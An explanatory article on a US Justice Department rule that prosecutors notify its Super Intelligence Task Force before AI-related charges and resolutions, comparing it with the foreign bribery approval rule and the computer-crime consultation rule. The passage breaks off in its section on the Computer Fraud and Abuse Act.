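# The US Justice Department's rule that prosecutors notify its Super Intelligence Task Force before AI-related charges and settlements

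## Who decides federal charges, and where the task force came from

The Super Intelligence Task Force is a group inside the US Justice Department that coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving artificial intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche set out its role in an internal memo dated 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official name for all AI, including software that sorts email. Federal prosecutors must now notify the task force before they bring AI-related charges and, if it asks, before they resolve such cases. How much this changes depends on who already had authority over charges and settlements.

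### Who brings federal charges

The country has 94 federal court districts, and a US attorney's office prosecutes federal crimes in each. The president appoints the US attorneys, normally with the Senate's consent. Their offices handle most federal criminal cases from start to finish. A handful of prosecutors, called the case team, work with investigators from an agency such as the FBI, decide what they can prove, and propose a charge to their supervisors. For a felony, they then usually go to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear evidence in private and vote on whether to indict. The grand jurors can refuse to indict, but prosecutors choose which charges to put in front of them.

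The Justice Department also has prosecutors at its Washington headquarters. The Criminal Division, the National Security Division and the Antitrust Division, each led by an assistant attorney general, bring some cases themselves and share others with the US attorneys' offices. The department added a National Fraud Enforcement Division in 2026. The Civil Division handles lawsuits in which the government seeks money or a court order, not a prison sentence.

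The attorney general, the deputy attorney general and the associate attorney general rank above the divisions, in that order. By long custom, the deputy oversees criminal work and the associate oversees mostly civil work. The task force has one leader from each office, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general in the deputy's office. But Woodward has also made a habit of intervening in pending criminal cases against corporations, observers told CBS News for *You can't put a company in jail*.

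The attorney general has final legal authority over nearly all of these decisions. US attorneys work under the attorney general's direction, and the president can remove them. Headquarters (the leadership and the specialist divisions) can therefore take over a case, or order a case team to drop it, without any special rule about AI. But headquarters often doesn't learn about a case in time to intervene. Federal prosecutors charge tens of thousands of people a year, and the leadership hears about only a small share of those cases before the charges are public. A duty to notify provides that information earlier, even if it gives nobody a new power.

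### Notification, consultation and approval

The Justice Manual is the department's internal rulebook for its lawyers. It covers subjects from press statements to the death penalty, and in many places it requires prosecutors to involve headquarters before they act. These requirements have three levels of strictness.

Under a notification requirement, prosecutors must inform someone of a decision, as when a US attorney's office that turns down an immigration case must report this to the department's leadership in an "Urgent Report".

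Consultation means that prosecutors must ask for advice but do not have to follow it. Before charging someone under the main federal computer-crime statute, they must consult specialists in the Criminal Division.

Approval means that prosecutors may not go ahead without permission. Foreign bribery charges need the Criminal Division's permission.

The immigration reports cover decisions that prosecutors have already made, whereas the AI rule calls for notice beforehand, when somebody can still object. The rules also differ in who gives permission. Some let the US attorney, who may work in the same office as the case team, approve a decision without going to Washington.

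The three levels are also less distinct in practice than on paper. If a prosecutor notifies officials who outrank everyone in the office and those officials raise concerns, the prosecutor has no formal duty to wait, but many would.

### How cases end without a trial

Lawyers call the ending of a case without trial a resolution. The word covers several quite different outcomes:

- In a plea, the defendant admits guilt, usually under a written agreement about the charges and sometimes about the sentence. A judge must accept the plea.
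- In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges against a company and then hold off. The company typically pays a penalty, cooperates and repairs its internal controls. If it meets the conditions for the agreed period, prosecutors drop the charges.
- A non-prosecution agreement is a similar bargain, except that prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps its side.
- A declination is a decision not to prosecute. Often nobody outside the case learns of it, but in corporate matters the department sometimes publishes a letter with its reasons.
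- In a civil settlement, the government ends a lawsuit, or agrees not to start one, in return for money or promises. There is no conviction.

Pleas and deferred prosecution agreements go before a judge, although judges have limited power to reject a deferred prosecution agreement. Non-prosecution agreements and declinations don't need to go before a judge, so review inside the department is often the only check on what the case team has agreed to. This is one reason it matters whether the task force asks to be notified of resolutions as well as charges.

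### The general charging policy

AI cases also fall under the general policy on federal charging. Attorney General Pam Bondi set that policy on 5 February 2025 in a memo to all employees, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). Bondi described the charging decision as having two steps.

Prosecutors first ask whether federal charges are appropriate. They consider whether there is probable cause to believe that someone committed a federal crime in their district, whether a prosecution would serve a substantial federal interest, and whether there are alternatives to prosecuting. They may not be influenced by a person's political associations, activities or beliefs, by personal animosity, or by the effect on their own careers.

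Second, they choose the charges. Bondi's core principle is that, "in the absence of unusual facts", prosecutors should charge and pursue the most serious offense they can readily prove. The most serious offenses are those that carry the death penalty, or else the longest mandatory minimum sentences and the heaviest recommendation under the Sentencing Guidelines, the advisory scale that federal judges consult. If the evidence would readily prove either of two fraud offenses and only one carries a mandatory minimum, the default is to charge that one.

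Prosecutors can depart from the default with approval from a US attorney, an assistant attorney general or a supervisor designated by one of them, and they must record their reasons in the file. So a US attorney's office can approve its own exceptions, and two offices could choose different charges on similar facts without anyone in Washington comparing the cases. The memo makes each US attorney and assistant attorney general responsible for compliance, under the deputy attorney general's oversight.

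For the same reason, prosecutors may not use charges as leverage to extract a guilty plea. They also may not abandon pending charges for a deal that contradicts how serious they considered the conduct when they filed. Bondi gave the example of a prosecutor who files racketeering or terrorism charges and later drops them in a deal, which the memo treats as rarely appropriate.

A footnote on the first page of Bondi's memo disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so defendants cannot enforce its rules. The memo does not mention AI. Its priorities include immigration, cartels, human trafficking and attacks on police officers.

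This policy tends to change when the leadership does. Bondi took the core principle from a May 2017 memo. The department dropped that approach in January 2021 and issued a different policy in December 2022, which Bondi then rescinded. Blanche became deputy attorney general in March 2025 and acting attorney general in April 2026, according to *Ethics Complaint Against Todd Blanche* (2026), by the Democracy Defenders Fund and Lawyers Defending American Democracy. The department now omits "acting" from his title. He can amend Bondi's policy or replace it with another memo. The rules above date from February 2025, and a lawyer with a live case should check the current Justice Manual before relying on them.

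### From state AI laws to AI crime

The oldest part of the task force dealt with state AI laws and had nothing to do with crime. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against a "patchwork" of state AI regulation. Bondi carried out one of its instructions on 9 January 2026, in a memo founding the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy of light national regulation. It was to argue that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason.

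The attorney general or a designee would chair the group, with the associate attorney general as vice chair. Bondi drew its other members from the offices of the deputy and associate attorneys general, the Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. She did not include the Criminal Division, although the attorney general could add members later.

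The AI Litigation Task Force could not strike down a state law by itself. The law firm Baker Botts explained in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that the Commerce Department would first have to identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department would then have to sue, and a court would have to grant an injunction. The firm expected this to be slow.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and statements. The White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Outside government, the term typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

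The order changed the label but not the legal category, which is the important point for prosecutors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. Dickey, a lawyer writing in *AI by any other name?*, also read the order as leaving existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The statutory definition is broad. It covers, roughly, any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, including chatbots and a bank's fraud detector. That definition may change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, which ended on 28 November.

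The White House and executives of leading AI companies reached an accord the same day. It is a separate document from the order, as Compton (2026) made clear in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a criminal statute, so prosecutors could not charge a company simply for breaking it.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body whose name is easily confused with that of the Justice Department's task force. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump describing its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary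 of defense.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules. They also want AI companies to report breaches and other incidents early, and Michael is to build the system for doing so. These reports are separate from the notification rule, which requires prosecutors to notify the Justice Department's own task force.

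Blanche's memo came two days before that meeting, but the public did not learn of the task force until 5 November. The department's stated purpose was to keep three groups from misusing AI: foreign states and those they sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. This list comes from J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an automated write-up of the official release. Weiss added that companies should keep "vigorous internal controls" so that their systems behave as intended.

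Under the memo, the task force would absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes, according to Stanciuc, who cited a report by the news site Nextgov. It also serves as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, as Dille (2026) described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. One group therefore sues states over their AI laws, hears about AI prosecutions before they begin, and deals with the White House on AI policy. The department did not disclose how many people would work on the task force or how much it would cost.

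On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the task force, announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use SI.

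## What the notification rule says and what it leaves open

In outline, the rule requires prosecutors to notify the task force before bringing AI-related charges, and before resolutions if the task force asks. Blanche's internal memo of 13 October may well define terms or set deadlines missing from this outline.

In early coverage of the task force, Stanciuc described its duties under the memo and J News Network reported on the department's 5 November release, but neither mentioned notification. These omissions don't show that the memo lacks such a rule, but anyone relying on the outline should first check it against the memo. Any closer reading of the outline is inference, not the memo's text or a law firm's interpretation of it.

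### Who must notify, and about which charges

Federal prosecutors must notify the task force. That presumably includes prosecutors in the headquarters divisions as well as the US attorneys' offices, since both bring charges. It's less clear who gives notice when they share a case. If a US attorney's office and the National Security Division jointly investigate a theft of chip designs, each could assume the other has already told the task force.

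The harder question is what makes a charge "AI-related". Most people would call it an AI crime to steal a model from the company that built it, use a chatbot to write phishing emails, or lie to investors about what a product's AI can do. But a drug dealer who asks a chatbot to translate a text message has also used AI, and a bank may catch a forged check with software that meets the federal definition of AI.

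If the rule covers every case in which AI played some part, prosecutors will have to send notices about a large and growing share of ordinary crime, and the task force will struggle to read them. If it covers only cases in which prosecutors must prove something about AI, it will miss AI-written phishing emails, because wire fraud doesn't depend on who or what wrote the message. Blanche probably intended something in between. The case team would then have to judge which cases qualify, and a team that didn't want Washington involved could describe the AI as incidental.

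Prosecutors may also learn that AI was involved only after charging a suspect. Agents often search a suspect's phone only after an arrest, and might then find that a chatbot wrote the scam messages. Prosecutors would presumably have to notify the task force if they went back to the grand jury for new charges, but if they kept the original charges, the task force might never hear about the AI.

The department announced the task force 23 days after the 13 October memo. If the rule took effect with the memo and covered investigations that were already open, some defense lawyers may have been negotiating over charges in those weeks without knowing that prosecutors had to notify the task force.

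### How early, and how much to send

Notifying the task force "before" charges or a settlement could mean a month ahead or ten minutes ahead. If the task force learns of an indictment only that morning, it can prepare a press statement but can do little to influence which charges prosecutors bring.

But a long waiting period would be unworkable in some cases. When a suspect is about to flee, prosecutors can begin with a criminal complaint, a sworn statement that a judge can approve the same day. After an arrest on a complaint, they generally have 30 days to file an indictment. Prosecutors also sometimes indict in the last few days of the five-year time limit that applies to most federal crimes. A workable rule would need to include an exception for emergencies and specify whether a complaint counts as a charge. If only an indictment does, the task force could first learn of a case from news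 of the arrest.

The content of the notice matters about as much as its timing. The notice could be a two-line email with the defendant's name and the proposed offense, or it could include the draft indictment and the prosecution memo, the internal document in which the case team sets out its evidence and the case's weaknesses. The short email would let the task force count AI cases and see which offices bring them. If the purpose is consistent charging, the task force needs the longer version, because whether two offices are treating similar conduct differently depends on facts such as how much money the victims lost or whether an engineer ignored warnings.

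Grand jury secrecy complicates notification. Prosecutors can generally share grand jury evidence with department lawyers who work on or supervise the same criminal case. But in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the department's civil lawyers need a court order to obtain such evidence for a civil suit. The task force handles both criminal and civil cases, so it can't simply circulate a detailed notice that includes grand jury evidence to everyone who works for it.

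### Charges and resolutions have different triggers

Prosecutors must notify the task force of charges without being asked, but they must notify it of resolutions only if it asks. To ask, the task force must already know about the case. It should know if prosecutors have charged someone, because they had to notify it then, but it may not know about a case that ends without charges.

| How the case ends | Automatic notice before charges? | Notice before the resolution? |
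|---|---|---|
| Plea to charges already filed | Yes | If the task force asks |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Yes; prosecutors usually file the charges and the agreement together | If the task force asks, though the notice of charges may reveal the deal |
| Non-prosecution agreement | No, because there are no charges | If the task force knows of the case and asks |
| Declination | No, because there are no charges | If the task force knows of the case and asks |
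| Civil settlement with no criminal case | Probably not | Unclear |

Companies often push for a non-prosecution agreement or a declination because it spares them a charge. So the task force could miss some of the corporate outcomes that would interest it most. The duty to report resolutions may even apply only after prosecutors have filed charges, in which case the rule would give the task force no right to ask about these outcomes.

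The task force could get around much of this with a standing request, such as one for notice before any resolution with a company that develops AI models. If the memo allows standing requests, prosecutors could end up giving notice of resolutions almost automatically in whole categories of cases. But if each request must name a particular case, the task force will be able to ask only about cases it happens to hear of from case teams, investigators or the companies' lawyers.

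In the ordinary sense of the word, a charge is a criminal accusation, so a civil lawsuit wouldn't trigger the duty to notify the task force. Yet the task force's job includes coordinating civil enforcement, according to Dille, and it can't coordinate lawsuits it doesn't know about. For example, if a contractor exaggerated the accuracy of an AI product it sold to a federal agency, the department could sue under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times the government's losses, without ever bringing a criminal charge. Either the memo deals with such cases separately, or the task force will have to learn of them through Woodward's oversight of the department's civil work.

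### Who receives the notices, and why

J News Network's account of the release names no members besides the two leaders, Woodward and Weiss. The task force absorbed the AI Litigation Task Force, which Bondi had staffed to sue states. If Blanche kept those members and added nobody, lawyers who specialize in constitutional claims would be reading notices about hacking and fraud. A group reviewing criminal charges would need people from the Criminal Division and the National Security Division.

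The department has given reasons for creating the task force, but not for requiring prosecutors to notify it before charging someone. In the statements that J News Network reproduced, Blanche spoke of prosecuting people who use AI to target taxpayers, critical infrastructure or national security. Woodward said that the task force would "promote innovation and prevent the misuse of Super Intelligence". Weiss wanted to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response", which seems to refer to reporting by companies, not prosecutors.

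One plausible reason for the rule is consistency. When the Justice Department released its compliance guidance in December, Woodward said it was meant to give companies "predictability." He was talking about how prosecutors assess compliance programs, but companies would presumably want charging decisions to be predictable too. It's also easier to compare cases before the charges are public.

Another reason is to stop the department from contradicting itself. The task force is now responsible for challenging state AI laws in court, in support of the president's policy of light regulation. If a US attorney's office prosecuted a developer on the theory that it had a broad duty to prevent misuse of its model, a state could quote the indictment in defense of its own law. Early notice would give the task force a chance to ask for narrower wording. This second reason is more awkward for the department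 because it means AI policy could influence a criminal charge.

The notices would also help the task force write rules for AI prosecutions, by showing which kinds of AI crime prosecutors encounter and where offices disagree. Its job of writing those rules might also let it fill the gaps in the notification rule, by defining "AI-related" or setting a deadline, without another memo from Blanche. It wouldn't have to publish such instructions. In its public December guidance, the department said it wouldn't act as a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. But that guidance was for companies, whereas instructions on when to send a notice concern only prosecutors.

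### Whether the task force can stop a case

The outline calls for notification, not approval, so it gives the task force no veto and no right to make prosecutors wait. Stanciuc writes that the task force steers AI-related prosecutions, while Dille writes that it coordinates enforcement. Steering might include choosing the charges, whereas coordinating might only mean keeping offices informed. But these are journalists' descriptions, and they don't establish what the memo allows.

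The task force's leaders can intervene in cases without a veto. US attorneys ordinarily report to the attorney general through the deputy attorney general, so if Weiss objects to a charge, Weiss's boss can order the US attorney to hold it. Woodward may also step in, judging by his record in corporate cases. A US attorney who disagreed with either of them could appeal to the deputy or to Blanche, but few would do so over an ordinary case.

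Whether notification works as approval in practice will probably depend on what prosecutors do after they send a notice. If they can go ahead at once, someone at headquarters has to step in to stop a charge, and most cases will proceed because nobody there will have the time or interest to intervene. If prosecutors get used to waiting for a reply, the task force can hold up a case by not answering. Officials have little reason to study a notice about one person's scam emails but good reason to study one about a large AI company, so the rule could be a formality in the first case and close to an approval requirement in the second.

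### What the White House might learn

Blanche said in November that the Justice Department's task force would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force will therefore know about unannounced charges, possibly against major AI companies, while it works with officials who set policy for those companies.

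Officials can discuss AI crime in general without difficulty, but discussing a particular suspect is harder. Since Watergate, administrations have usually restricted contact between the White House and the department about individual cases, but these restrictions are policies that a president or attorney general can change. Grand jury rules are firmer and bar prosecutors from sharing most grand jury evidence outside the department, though an exception lets them share evidence involving foreign intelligence with intelligence and national security officials. Clayton could therefore receive evidence about a foreign government's hackers who use AI, but normally not evidence about an American startup accused of defrauding its investors.

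## Foreign bribery: a rule that requires headquarters approval

In foreign bribery cases, federal prosecutors need permission from headquarters before they open an investigation. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which Congress passed in 1977, bars companies and individuals from paying foreign officials to win or keep business. It also requires publicly held companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. The approval rule is much stricter than the AI notification rule. It is also old enough to give some idea of how central review affects charges and settlements, including when the people at headquarters change.

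### What prosecutors need permission for

Section 9-47.110 of the Justice Manual bars anyone from starting a Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) investigation or prosecution without "the express authorization of the Criminal Division". The rule also covers cases under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand or take bribes.

A prosecutor who comes across signs of foreign bribery, even in an unrelated investigation, should also tell the Criminal Division's Fraud Section immediately. An office that follows this rule can't wait until an indictment is ready before involving Washington. Unless the head of the Criminal Division agrees otherwise, the Fraud Section's lawyers conduct the case. In practice, the section's FCPA Unit does this, often alongside a US attorney's office.

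The section doesn't mention approval of settlements, but headquarters has little need for such a rule because its own lawyers run the investigation and negotiate how it ends. The AI rule gives the task force far less control. A case team may investigate for years before it has to notify the task force, and nothing in the outline of the rule lets the task force assign its own lawyers.

The manual justifies "centralized supervision" by saying that these cases are unusually difficult. Prosecutors may have to interview witnesses abroad about their dealings with senior officials, or subpoena bank accounts that those officials secretly own. An arrest could cause a diplomatic dispute. Some AI cases raise similar problems, such as the theft of a model by a foreign government's hackers, but a case against a startup that lied to American investors about its software would raise few of them.

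### What one unit's control produced

Because a single unit handled nearly all the cases, it could turn its own practice into published policy. In April 2016 the department began a pilot program that offered reduced penalties to companies that reported their own foreign bribery. In November 2017 it made the program permanent and added a presumption against prosecuting companies that reported themselves and met other conditions, according to Moore's *DOJ Makes Major Move to Expand Leniency for Companies*. The Criminal Division later applied the policy to all its corporate cases. A version for the whole department followed on 10 March 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

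The Criminal Division also publishes a guide to the FCPA with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases under the same law. A company that is unsure about a planned transaction can ask the department for an opinion. The guide and the opinions would be hard to provide if 94 offices each interpreted the statute in their own way.

Some settlement terms have barely changed over the years. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) recounts that BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012. Stericycle, a waste management company, signed one of the same length in 2022, as did Scoular, an agricultural company accused of having customs brokers bribe Mexican border officials, in July 2026. The penalties ranged from about $10 million for Scoular to more than $84 million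 for Stericycle, which also settled with the SEC. Three agreements are a small sample, and length is probably the easiest term to standardize. Still, a lawyer could have guessed the length of Scoular's agreement from BizJet's, even though 14 years and three changes of president separated them.

That kind of knowledge is worth money, and it supports a specialist defense bar. Large firms have dedicated FCPA practices, staffed partly by former prosecutors, and they publish regular reviews of what the unit has charged and settled. One of these, WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026), has yearly counts of the department's cases back to 2010, including related charges such as money laundering. Averaged by presidency, they look like this:

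| Years | President | Corporate cases per year | Individuals charged per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | Obama | 9.3 | 13.6 |
| 2017–2020 | Trump | 7.3 | 35.3 |
| 2021–2024 | Biden | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| 2025 | Trump | 2 | 5 |

These counts measure how active the department was, not whether it treated similar companies alike. Testing consistency would require comparing penalties for similar bribes with and without central approval, but the approval rule has covered nearly every foreign bribery case, so very few cases without it are available for comparison. The evidence that central review makes outcomes more consistent is therefore mostly indirect: the published policies, the standard terms, and clients' willingness to pay lawyers who know them.

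The approval rule's effect on speed is similarly hard to judge. Prosecutors began investigating the voting-machine company Smartmatic in 2018 and didn't indict its parent until 2025. They filed a sealed complaint against Charles Finkel, a former executive at a security-printing company, in October 2022, and he pleaded guilty four years later. One of the BizJet defendants, whose charges the department announced in 2013, wasn't arrested until May 2026, in Panama. Foreign evidence and missing defendants would slow these cases under any system, so the delays are little evidence of how much waiting for approval slows a case. They do suggest that central review can't be expected to make a complicated corporate case quick.

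### Legal theories that courts rarely tested

WilmerHale's counts add up to 118 corporate cases between 2010 and 2025. Yet the indictment of Smartmatic's parent, SGO Corporation, was the department's first FCPA indictment of a company in 15 years. Almost all the other companies settled. A company that settles doesn't usually ask a court whether prosecutors have read the statute correctly, and the unit can then treat the settlement as support for the same reading in the next case.

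In March 2026, for example, the department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company that had allegedly bribed a doctor to get a public hospital to buy its products. The department considered the doctor a "foreign official" because the French state owned the hospital. That may well be right, since courts have accepted that employees of some state-owned bodies are foreign officials. But Balt had reported itself and wanted to avoid prosecution, so it had little reason to argue the point before a judge.

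When defendants do argue, the department sometimes loses. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected its view that it could use conspiracy law to charge a foreign executive whom the FCPA didn't otherwise cover. Hoskins was an individual facing prison, and individuals have much stronger reasons than companies to go to trial. But many of their trials are decided on the evidence and don't address how far the statute reaches. A jury convicted Ramón Rovirosa of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company, but in April 2026 a judge acquitted him because prosecutors hadn't called the translators of key messages as witnesses. The department has appealed.

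Defenders of the system reply that companies got predictability in return. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Issues New FCPA Policy Offering Incentives to Encourage Disclosure* said the 2017 policy was meant to encourage companies to come forward by "creating certainty" about how their cases might end. A board that has just discovered bribery in a foreign subsidiary probably cares more about the likely cost of reporting it than about whether an appeals court would accept the government's theory.

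This is a good reply about settlements, but it doesn't address the complaint about the law's reach. A company can know roughly what a settlement will cost and still not know which payments are illegal. That may be how the department could advertise certainty while President Trump called FCPA enforcement "overexpansive and unpredictable" in February 2025.

The department's charging decisions can puzzle even specialists. In November 2026 it announced its first case under the 2023 law, against Ada Serrano, a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. Serrano allegedly took bribes from a Tennessee company that arranged consulate appointments for its clients. Prosecutors haven't publicly charged the company or its employees. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) could only list possible reasons: charges might come later, the company might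 have cooperated, or its payments might fall within the FCPA's exception for small sums that speed up routine official work. Central approval may mean someone at headquarters has compared the case with others, but outsiders can't see the comparison.

AI prosecutions could develop the same way. Courts have said little about when a developer is criminally responsible for what other people do with its model. If the task force used the notices it receives to promote one theory of liability, and companies kept settling, that theory could become standard practice before any judge had considered it.

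### How the approval rule changed in 2025

On 5 February 2025, the same day she issued her general charging policy, Bondi loosened the approval rule for bribery connected to cartels and similar groups. For an initial 90 days, the Justice Department's *Total Elimination of Cartels and Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2025) let US attorneys' offices investigate and charge these cases without the Criminal Division's permission or the Fraud Section's lawyers. The offices had to give the FCPA Unit 24 hours' notice before seeking charges and, if the unit asked, show it any memos they had already written. Bondi told the unit not to require new paperwork.

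This is a useful model for interpreting the AI rule because it specifies how early prosecutors must give notice and how much they must send, both of which the outline leaves open. Twenty-four hours is enough time to call somebody senior and get a charge delayed, but not to study a complicated case.

Bondi let prosecutors file most cartel-related terrorism charges on 24 hours' notice, but they still needed the National Security Division's agreement before offering a plea deal. Headquarters therefore kept more control over the deal than over the charge, whereas the AI rule is weaker at the end of a case than at the beginning. Bondi also gave headquarters prosecutors a week to propose standard descriptions of four gangs for charging documents nationwide. These would make cases more alike without individual approval, and the task force could try something similar with AI prosecutions.

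Five days later Trump signed an order that went in the opposite direction. *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025) stopped new FCPA investigations and cases for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception, and called for a review of every existing one. Once new guidelines were out, the attorney general would have to specifically authorize each case.

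Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, issued those guidelines on 9 June, after four months. The Justice Department's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) require the head of the Criminal Division or somebody more senior to authorize any new investigation or case. That is a lower rank than Trump's order specified, but a stricter requirement than the Justice Manual's, which calls for the division's permission without naming who must give it. WilmerHale concluded that Blanche had apparently ended the cartel exception too. If so, prosecutors handling cartel-related bribery went from needing approval to only having to give notice, and back to needing approval, in about four months.

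Blanche also changed the criteria for approval. Prosecutors must now consider whether the bribery helped cartels, took business from identifiable American companies, or threatened national security, for example by corrupting officials in charge of defense or critical infrastructure. They should concentrate on large bribes and serious efforts to conceal bribery, and leave routine business courtesies alone. They should also consider whether another country could prosecute instead.

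### What has happened since

The effects were visible by June 2025, when Blanche announced that the department had closed about half of the investigations it had inherited. WilmerHale reported that the FCPA Unit shrank from about 40 prosecutors in mid-2024 to 22, while Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* put the number at roughly a dozen. The department also ended four corporate agreements early and dropped some indicted cases just before trial, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). Companies agreed to pay US authorities about $118 million in 2025, down from more than $1.58 billion in 2024, although one settlement accounted for over $661 million of the 2024 total.

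The approval rule doesn't explain all of this. The same rule applied during Trump's first term, when the department charged more people than at any other time in WilmerHale's counts. The SEC, which the Justice Manual doesn't bind, brought no FCPA cases in 2025 either, for the first time in 25 years. And in May 2026 the department got a judge to dismiss charges against two defendants whom a jury had convicted in 2023 of bribing soccer officials. Those officials didn't work for governments, so the approval rule didn't apply. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), the US attorney in Brooklyn told the court that the case no longer fit the administration's priorities.

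The president and the attorney general can change enforcement policy with or without an approval rule. I think central control mostly lets them do so faster.

Every new case already needed the Criminal Division's approval, and a few dozen lawyers in one unit did most of the work. Central control had made foreign bribery cases more alike, and it also let one order and a four-page memo change nearly all of them at once. If each US attorney's office had run its own bribery cases, headquarters would first have had to find them. The AI rule doesn't require approval, but its notices would give headquarters a list of AI-related cases.

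The department also applied the new guidelines to cases charged before they existed. In 2024, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged scheme to pay about $250 million in bribes for solar energy contracts and hide the bribery from American investors. Adani's lawyers reportedly met senior department officials in Washington, and in May 2026 the department asked to drop the case. When Judge Nicholas Garaufis demanded reasons, the department answered that the conduct had happened abroad, hadn't affected American companies, and met none of the criteria in Blanche's guidelines.

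Adani's lawyers had also suggested that a planned $10 billion investment in the United States might be part of a resolution. The department denied that this influenced its decision, and Adani swore that he knew of no promise made in return for the dismissal. In August Garaufis dismissed the charges but criticized the department's "highly unusual" move, Law360 reported in *Judge Lets Feds Drop Adani Fraud Counts But Rebukes DOJ*. The dismissal was with prejudice, according to The New Indian Express's *US judge drops all criminal charges against billionaire Gautam Adani* (2026), so a later administration can't revive the case.

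The department still enforces the FCPA. Besides the Scoular agreement, it won a trial in August 2026 against Asante Berko, a former investment banker accused of bribing Ghanaian officials, and secured two more guilty pleas in October. It advertised for new prosecutors in June, the same month that three members of the FCPA Unit announced they were leaving. Miller & Chevalier, however, described the pace of enforcement in the second quarter as slow.

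With so few cases, people can ask why the department chose each one. In March 2026, SGO asked a court to dismiss its indictment as selective and vindictive. It argued that prosecutors had singled it out partly for Smartmatic's role in the 2020 election and its defamation suits against the president's allies, and it cited the 15 years without a corporate indictment. The government replied that career prosecutors had opened the investigation in 2018 and that it indicted the company only after settlement talks failed. Whatever the merits of SGO's motion, when the department has long treated companies one way, a company it treats differently can cite that record.

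It's also less certain now that a single unit will keep control of foreign bribery cases. In August 2026 the Criminal Division renamed the Fraud Section the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Justice Department Shuffles Enforcement To Fraud Division With New Regulations and Priorities*. Sidley's *DOJ Rule Filing Helps Make White Collar Fraud Enforcement Restructuring Final* says the new National Fraud Enforcement Division may be able to take foreign bribery cases that involve taxpayer-funded programs. Two divisions could then interpret the same statute differently, which the approval rule was meant to prevent.

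Companies also cannot count on the current priorities lasting. Under the usual five-year statute of limitations, prosecutors could bring charges over a bribe paid in late 2026 well into the next presidency. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in March 2026 to extend the period to ten years, which would give later administrations more time to prosecute conduct that this one has not.

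## Computer crime: a rule that requires consultation

Federal prosecutors must consult specialists at headquarters before charging someone with hacking. This rule is more demanding than the AI notification rule and less demanding than the foreign bribery rule. Of the older rules, it is the closest to AI in subject. The department wrote it to deal with a fast-changing technology and a vague statute that courts and prosecutors were interpreting in different ways.

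### A crime that depends on "authorization"

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 and last amended it in 2008, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. Among other things, the act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and even reading a file can count as obtaining information. Whether someone has committed a federal crime therefore often depends on authorization, but Congress never defined "without authorization." An owner might withhold authorization through a password, a rule in an employee handbook, or a clause in a website's terms of service.

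Courts disagreed about which of these counted. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up women's records for personal reasons, against the agency's rules. Two years later, in *United States v. Nosal*, the appeals court in San Francisco held that breaking an employer's rules on the use of data did not violate the act, so the same conduct could be a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

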